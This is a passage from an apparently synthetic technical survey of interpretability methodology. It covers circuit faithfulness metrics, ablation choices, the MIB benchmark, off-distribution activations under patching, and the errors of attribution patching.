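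| Keep each circuit head only at the token positions the circuit specifies | Keep it at all positions | Lower |
| About seven ABC prompts per template in the mean | More prompts | Rises steadily with the number |
| Combine both orders of the names | Score each order separately | Higher when the subject comes first ("John and Mary … John") than when the indirect object does ("Mary and John … John") |
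| Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

When they ablated edges and kept the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%. They find this concerning because this test best matches the original hypothesis, since Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions. Wang and colleagues had tested the circuit by ablating nodes.

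Node ablation leaves every connection between circuit heads intact, including those the proposed circuit omits, while edge ablation removes the omitted connections. Keeping heads only at their specified positions also removes more of the model than keeping them at every position. Both changes raised the score, which suggests that the extra parts they removed had a net effect against the correct answer.

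A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is not better than a perfect score, because the circuit must be missing something that weakens that preference in the full model. A score below 0% means that the circuit favors the wrong name. According to Miller and colleagues, such scores would have given the IOI researchers much less confidence in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

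### The order of averaging

The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Let m be the full model's logit difference on a prompt and f the circuit's. The two ways to average are

$$\text{ratio of means} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f]}{\mathbb{E}[m]} \qquad\qquad \text{mean of ratios} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f}{m}\right]$$

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. Two invented prompts show how far apart the results can be.

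| | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 100% (ratio of means) or 187.5% (mean of ratios) |

The circuit's logit difference is off by 1 from the full model's on both prompts. These errors cancel in the ratio of means because they have opposite signs. The mean of ratios exaggerates the mismatch because an error of 1 is 200% of a full-model difference of 0.5.

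Miller and colleagues found several IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. For example, a circuit difference of 2 and a full-model difference of 0.01 would give 20,000%. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average.

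Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that most of the extreme scores are harmless. To check whether scores vary because a single circuit has to fit many prompts, they first searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, but the scores still varied widely. On a subject–verb agreement task, one prompt's circuit missed the full model's effect by up to 20 times that effect, while most circuits for prompts with the same sentence template were close to the full model.

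The extreme scores came mostly from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero. Before it was divided by that effect, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others.

The small denominator is only part of their explanation. They also found that when the model's effect is larger, most of the increase comes from the most important edges, while minor edges contribute about as much as before. They call this selective contribution scaling. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 8 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the edges outside it contribute 1 and 0.5, respectively. The circuit accounts for 89% of the first effect but only 67% of the second, even though its absolute error is smaller on the second (0.5 rather than 1).

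Wu and colleagues therefore prefer the ratio of means, which gives less weight to prompts with small effects. They add that discovery algorithms usually sum each edge's scores over all prompts, so they search for a circuit that explains the total effect, and the ratio of means measures how much of that effect the circuit explains.

Their account explains scores in the tens of thousands of percent better than it explains the wide spread among ordinary prompts, since they set out mainly to explain extreme values. They also studied circuits found by an algorithm, whereas Miller and colleagues studied one found by hand. With the ratio of means, errors on different prompts can still cancel out.

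A score from a single prompt can also mislead because adding edges to a circuit can make its score worse. For one prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 edges came within 27% of the full model's effect, while some larger circuits were off by about 80 times that effect. A small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by coincidence, without computing the answer in the same way.

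### The docstring and sports circuits

In a four-layer attention-only model, the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak tested it by resample-ablating all other nodes and counting how often the correct name had the highest logit. The test did not use the edges and token positions they had specified for the circuit.

When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. They suggest that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit more if they had tested it with mean ablation of edges, and less if they had used resample ablation of edges.

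Keeping the circuit only at its specified positions lowered the docstring score considerably but had raised the IOI score. The docstring score probably fell because the circuit does important computation at positions that its description leaves out. Since the direction of the effect depends on the circuit, researchers cannot correct for this choice with a general rule.

The most extreme result was for the sports circuit, whose accuracy fell to 0% under resample ablation, though the original study had not claimed to find a complete circuit.

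### Statistical tests of circuits

A faithfulness score does not indicate how high a score a circuit needs, or whether a random circuit would do as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these questions into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit may win on 40–60% of them.
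- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should usually matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to it.

They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models, whose true circuits are known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

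| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a circuit passes when the data don't show a clear violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real violation.

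The circuits that failed were still far more faithful than random ones. Shi and colleagues compared them using the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the full model's, so that errors in opposite directions could not cancel out. By this measure, the IOI and year-comparison circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the year-comparison circuit's edges without making either circuit less faithful. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as they removed more edges, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as its negative heads.

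One of Shi and colleagues' results depended on the ablation method. With symmetric token replacement, knocking out the IOI or year-comparison circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model, a pattern Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found for heads on the IOI task. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Under token replacement, knocking out the whole model is the same as running it normally on the corrupted prompt, while knocking out only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit's quality.

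### Whether a repeated search finds the same circuit

Changing the method can also change which circuit a discovery algorithm finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample of prompts and measure how much it varies. They compare two circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

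Even the effect of patching a single edge varies across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was about half its mean, and gradient-based estimates varied even more relative to their mean.

Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets and ran the gradient-based method EAP-IG on each. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges with that overlap would share about 72 edges. The circuits varied more in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small.

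The average overlap was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. This average excludes subject–verb agreement, which they did not paraphrase, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

Varying the search settings had larger effects. The table shows five circuits for the year-comparison task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The last column is calculated from the circuit sizes and Jaccard indices that Méloux and colleagues report.

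| Scoring method | How scores combine across prompts | Replacement | Error | Edges | Edges shared with the first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 0.19 | 28 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean for each position | 0.41 | 33 | 14 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted activation | 0.20 | 16 | 16 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted activation | 0.20 | 10 | 3 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted activation | 0.20 | 17 | 4 |

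The "inputs" version averages gradients at points between the clean and corrupted inputs, and the "activations" version averages them at points between the clean and corrupted activations.

The third circuit has a Jaccard index of only 0.57 with the first because it is smaller; all 16 of its edges are in the first circuit. The last two circuits share only three or four edges with the first but have almost the same error as it does, so the error gives no reason to prefer one of these circuits over another.

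The IOI results for the same model are less informative because the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of prompts. Low overlap between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence about how stable a working circuit would be.

The discovery algorithm can affect which components are in a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani searched for circuits of heads and MLP layers with EAP-IG and with relevance patching. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

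Some of the variation comes from the estimates, and some may come from the model itself. Wu and colleagues developed a modified version of EAP-IG whose circuits were at least as stable across new samples of prompts, and often more stable, which suggests that better estimates can reduce the variation. They also found that models use different circuits for different sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between the circuits of one group and those of the other.

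In one test, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt and used it on a prompt with a different structure. The full model preferred plural verbs on the second prompt by 12 percentage points, and that prompt's own circuit preferred them by 7 points. The first prompt's circuit instead preferred singular verbs by 22 points. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways.

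This appears to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found between circuits from paraphrased prompts. Both findings could be right, because an average over many prompts can stay stable even if individual templates use different circuits. If so, the faithfulness of an averaged circuit depends on which templates are in the test set and in what proportions.

### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes

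The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, MIB, makes these choices in advance. Its test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from each prompt's fixed counterfactual, and its metric m is the logit difference between the two prompts' correct answers. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

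In the empty circuit, every component has its counterfactual activation, so the model gives the same output as on the counterfactual prompt. The benchmark's formula can give a very different score from the percentage in the IOI study. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 2 for the circuit and −4 for the empty circuit. The IOI formula gives 2/4 = 50%, and the benchmark's formula gives (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 75%.

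The benchmark then measures f at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and summarises the results in two scores. With k as the proportion of edges in the circuit, these are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Earlier researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so Mueller and colleagues introduced a score for each. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit performs the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best.

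Any amount by which f exceeds 1 improves CPR but worsens CMD. On the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the same EAP-IG method. These scores must come from different sets of circuits, because CPR cannot exceed 1 + CMD for the same set. A CPR of 3.20 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits moved the logit difference more than three times as far from the empty circuit's value as the full model did. These circuits perform the task very well but are poor explanations of how strongly the model prefers the right answer.

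Both scores also depend much more on large circuits than on small ones, because circuits with less than 1% of the model's edges account for only a hundredth of the range of k. If f stayed at 0 up to half of the edges and then rose steadily to 1, CMD would be 0.75, about what random circuits score. The benchmark is therefore a weak guide to the quality of the very small circuits that researchers find easiest to interpret.

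*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding negative components. A negative component with a strong effect enters the circuit early, which lowers f and moves it further from 1. But CMD can also penalise leaving the component out, since f may exceed 1 in a circuit with only the helpful components. Whether including it raises or lowers CMD therefore depends on which components are already in the circuit.

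Because the benchmark fixes the ablation and the metric, two methods' scores differ because of the circuits they found, not how researchers tested them. Fixing these choices doesn't show that they are right for every question. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual largely defines the task and that the metric also helps define it. For example, if the counterfactual IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object.

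## Activations the model never produces on natural inputs

Patching and ablation often put a model into an internal state that no natural input produces. Researchers can learn about the model's normal mechanism from such an experiment only if later layers respond to the altered state as they do to natural ones. Otherwise, a patch can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, or an ablation can harm performance for reasons that have little to do with the component's role. The disrupted attention patterns under Gaussian noise and the Gemma head whose effect appeared only under zero ablation may both be examples.

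### The same problem with altered inputs

The argument comes from research on input attribution, which tries to identify the pixels or words that a model's decision depends on. A common test deletes the pixels that a method ranks as important and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy could fall because deletion removes information or because it gives the model images unlike those it trained on.

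To separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar inputs, researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average value. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. When they retrained the classifier from scratch on damaged photographs, its accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of the images, so lost information cannot explain most of the original drop.

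Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deleted the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so this worst possible ranking looked like a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began deleting the informative features.

Retraining produces a different model from the one whose decisions the researcher wanted to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that scores from this test have a persistent bias connected with blurriness.

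Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, partly dispute the original argument. They point out that when a single trained model's prediction changes after a researcher replaces some features, the replacement is clearly the cause. The problem, in their view, is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model never learned from data how to respond to unfamiliar inputs. Its response to them therefore depends heavily on its random starting weights and other training choices.

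Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. The researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 95% probability of being positive. If it happens to give the mask token 90%, the word's importance is 5 points. If a model from another training run also gives "excellent" 95% but happens to give the mask token 30%, the importance is 65 points, although both models learned the same thing about "excellent".

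Hase and colleagues solve this by also training the model on inputs with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. But like retraining, this changes the model, so researchers who want to reverse-engineer an existing model have to change the intervention instead, or check how it affects later layers.

### Natural parts in an unnatural whole

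Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that combining natural activations can produce an unnatural state. This can apply to resample ablation, even though it inserts only activations that real prompts have produced. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

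Their general proof shows that swaps always stay within the natural states only if every value of each neuron can occur with every combination of values of the others. Real activations are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if one neuron encodes a landmark's city and another its country, natural prompts produce Paris with France and Rome with Italy, but patching only the city neuron can produce Paris with Italy. When the condition fails, the proof guarantees that some swaps leave the natural states, but not that most do or that it matters when they do.

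Replacing the whole residual stream at one token position avoids this mismatch within that position, because the entire vector comes from a real prompt. But later attention heads still combine it with the original prompt's activations at other positions.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three methods move activations in Llama-based models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions, such as prompts about men and prompts about women.
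- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that encodes a particular variable, then swaps only the part of the activation along that direction.

In its simplest form, DAS replaces the activation h_t with

$$\hat{h} = h_t + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t)\,u$$

Here h_s is the activation on the other prompt, and u is the learned direction, a unit vector. Training adjusts u, but not the model's weights, until the swap produces the answer the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

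Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. Under all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this result does not invalidate the methods, because some divergence has no effect on the conclusions.

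### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the unnatural part of the activation is a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

The rest of the computation is then the same as without v. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers respond only to a value's sign. Changing that value from 5 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of the state.

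Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's term, when it activates a hidden pathway: a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{unit 1} &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ \text{unit 2} &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\ \text{unit 3} &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

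ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. The circuit sums the three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is above 0. Each class has two natural states. Mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the average A state minus the average B state, to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
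| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns both B states into A, so it succeeds every time by the usual standard. But when the patched state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates, and when it is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), the whole score comes from unit 1, which the circuit also uses for a natural A state. Both patched states are unnatural, and you can't tell from the output alone which one used the hidden pathway through unit 3.

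A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score depends on unit 3 and on a number supplied by the context. When that number is 0, the patched state with unit 3 active is still classified as A, but at 0.9 it is classified as C, even though 0.9 never leads to C on natural inputs. Testing an intervention in one context therefore does not show that it is safe in others, and nobody can test every context.

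Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A researcher who claims only that a direction can control the model's output may not care how it does so. If the claim is that the model normally uses that direction, controlling the output through a hidden pathway is not evidence for that claim.

### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce. If h* is this average, the penalty is

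$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h^*)$$

The penalty is smallest when the patched activation equals the natural average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer. In a small network trained on artificial data, using a modified penalty instead of the usual training objective reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions found with the modified penalty also worked better on classes outside their training set.

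The penalty discourages all divergence, including the harmless kind. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. Even with the penalty, a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also applies only to interventions that researchers train, which excludes zero ablation and ordinary patching because they have no direction to adjust.

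### Planting hidden pathways

In a normal model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism, so researchers cannot check a method for detecting them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on two main tasks, subject–verb agreement and predicting "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

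Each planted unit reads the input x̃ of a later MLP layer at the last token and computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x̃ on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs 0 on all these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged. An intervention that pushes x̃ far enough along u activates the unit, which then affects the output, for example by shifting the logit difference between the two answers.

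Liu and Chen built four types of pathway:

- Silent pathways add new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijacking pathways push one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the push over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

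They reran each intervention with the pathways switched off. If the intervention had first produced the other prompt's answer, but the model returned to its original answer in the rerun, they labeled it a wrong-mechanism success.

### Distance from natural activations

An obvious way to look for patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the patched activation is from natural ones. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the most similar natural activation. Local-PCA distance is the distance to a flat surface fitted to 30 nearby natural activations.

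Liu and Chen evaluated each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a random genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5. On the gender task, both distances had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and type of pathway, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task.

A score below 0.5 means wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the model's decision after a small, ordinary-looking change to the activations, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. On the gender task, a researcher who kept only the successes closest to natural activations would therefore have increased the share that used the wrong mechanism.

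Distance did better when the test included failed interventions, with local-PCA distance scoring 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying interventions in which the pathways supplied over half of the decision. But researchers usually draw conclusions about mechanism from successful interventions, and the measure did not work on those.

### Testing what later layers do

Liu and Chen propose a test that examines later layers instead. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention and clamp these neurons, which means forcing any value outside the natural range back to its edge. If D is the logit difference after the intervention and D_c is the difference with clamping, the score is

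$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_c)\big)}{\text{median of } |D| \text{ on natural prompts}}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. For example, if the logit difference is 4 after the intervention and 1 with clamping, and its typical natural value is 2, the score is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so unnatural activity contributed 1.5 times the typical natural logit difference. If the divergence doesn't affect later layers, clamping changes nothing and the score is 0.

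The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among successful interventions across the four models and two tasks. For the last column, the researchers moved each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations, then clamped the neurons.

| Type of pathway | Local-PCA distance | Mahalanobis distance | Clamping | Fitting, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
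| Hijacking | 0.26–0.59 | 0.30–0.81 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.32–0.77 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.30–0.68 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping scores well when individual neurons leave their natural ranges, partly because of how the test is built. For a silent pathway, clamping a planted unit to its natural range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines the correct label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these high scores as a sanity check.

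In-range pathways are a harder test, and clamping scored at most 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Fitting the activations first raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, fitting did little better than guessing in GPT-2 (0.57) and no better than guessing in Qwen2.5-7B (0.48).

Small differences between scores mean little. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and another method's score changed by 0.21.

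### Software that flags unusual patches

Some software already warns researchers about unnatural activations by measuring distance. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a library for studying reward models, which score responses during the training of language models. It compares a patched activation a with the mean μ and covariance Σ of natural activations by the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D_M = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

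This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where natural activations vary little. The library flags an activation if the distance is above 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch changes the reward by at least 10% of the original gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and harmless otherwise. The reliability score is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious divergence, and the library gives a warning if the score falls below 0.7.

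Liu and Chen's results give little support to this approach. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.60 to 0.82 in GPT-2 but only 0.28 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, so it does not reliably transfer between models. Neither experiment tested it on reward models with planted pathways.

A large effect does not show that a patch bypasses the normal mechanism, because patching an important component should have a large effect even when the patch works through that mechanism. The library would label such a patch pernicious if the patched activations were also far from natural ones. It would not flag a patch that activated a hidden pathway while staying close to natural activations.

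The threshold of 2 also looks too low for the Mahalanobis formula. For normally distributed activations with d dimensions, the typical distance is about √d. The two models Nadaf studied have activations with 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural activation would have a distance of about 64. Unless the software rescales the distance, the check would flag almost every activation. Nadaf describes the check as only a partial mitigation.

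### Why trained interventions are riskier

Ordinary patching inserts whatever activation the other prompt produced. DAS instead searches for a direction that gives the predicted answer, and it can settle on a dormant pathway if that is easier to use than the normal mechanism. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues constructed a case in which patching a subspace succeeded through such a pathway.

Liu and Chen found this repeatedly when they trained DAS on models with planted pathways. On the gender task, silent, hijacking or distributed pathways accounted for over half of the decision in 81–100% of successes. On subject–verb agreement, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

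The researchers also trained DAS on the original models, then applied the swaps at up to four times their normal strength with the pathways present. The same three types of pathway dominated 31–77% of the successes on the gender task, so training on the altered model was not the only cause.

The researchers also tested restricted DAS, which cannot use the direction that ordinary DAS found or the 32 directions in which activations vary most. If those directions contain all the genuine information, restricted DAS should fail. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8–26% of examples when these pathways were present, mostly by using the pathways.

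Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS in GPT-2. On the gender task, it reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on these pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still depended mainly on these pathways. Liu and Chen did not test the penalty on the larger models.

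### How common the problem is

The planted pathways show what can happen when a model has a hidden pathway, but not how often normal models have one. To find out, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and added the IOI task for GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They counted successes with an HPC score above 1, meaning that unnatural activity supplied more than the typical natural preference for an answer.

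Replacing the whole residual stream at one token position produced no such cases in any model or task. Across mean-difference patching, ordinary DAS and DAS mixed with random directions, the highest rate was 0.8%, for ordinary DAS on the gender task in GPT-2.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in one model. The table shows the results after the researchers excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the direction in which activations vary most.

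| Model and task | Success rate | Successes | HPC above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 30.4% | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, subject–verb agreement | 32.7% | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, IOI | 23.8% | 611 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 2.8% | 71 | 10 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, subject–verb agreement | 6.0% | 154 | 49 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IOI | 8.0% | 206 | 0 |

In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS often succeeded without any sign of a hidden pathway, perhaps because the genuine information extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, restricted DAS rarely succeeded on subject–verb agreement. Almost a third of those successes, or only about 2% of all attempts, depended on neurons with activations outside their natural ranges.

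All the suspicious cases in Qwen2.5-7B came from interventions on the last token at layer 20. Whole-activation patches at the same place produced none, and ordinary DAS produced 2 among 808 successes. Natural prompts also activate the neurons involved, but less strongly. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because without a planted pathway they cannot confirm that the mechanism is wrong. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which makes the score less accurate.

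The low rates elsewhere do not rule out every kind of hidden pathway. When the researchers applied the same cut-off to wrong-mechanism successes in models with planted pathways, it flagged 80–94% of those that used silent, hijacking or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. If natural models contain hidden pathways that depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values, this check would miss nearly all of them. It would also miss a pathway that runs through attention heads, because it covers only MLP neurons at the last token. In the two largest models, it covered only every second MLP layer.

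The evidence is therefore reassuring mainly for whole-activation patches between matched prompts, which are among the least disruptive interventions. Liu and Chen did not test zero ablation, mean ablation or Gaussian noise, so their low rates are not evidence about those methods.

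## Errors of attribution patching

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the patching effects of all components at once, without a separate run of the model for each one. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents it as a fast way to find candidates for exact patching. The estimates assume that the metric changes linearly with each activation. When it doesn't, attribution patching can overestimate a component's effect or miss a component that exact patching would detect.

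### How gradients replace patched runs

For denoising, let M(a) be the metric in the corrupted run when the component's activation is a. The exact effect of the patch is

$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

The gradient ∇M(a_corr) gives the slope of the metric with respect to each number in the activation. Attribution patching multiplies these slopes by the changes in the activation:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

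Suppose the activation changes from (0, 2) to (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3). The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. For noising, the researcher instead multiplies the gradient in the clean run by the change from clean to corrupted.

Attribution patching gets all the activations from one forward pass on each prompt and all the slopes from one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. Exact patching needs another forward pass for every component.

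Nanda estimates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes, or 30,000 times less. Nanda calls such comparisons somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones. Patching each neuron separately would require many more patches. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

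Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to the connections (edges) between components. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient with respect to the later component's input. It scores every edge from the same three passes. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

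### The curvature that the estimate leaves out

A gradient describes the slope only at the starting point. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\text{exact effect} - \text{estimated effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives, the same kind of curvature that causes interaction effects. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the first error term, so the estimate tends to be less reliable for large changes.

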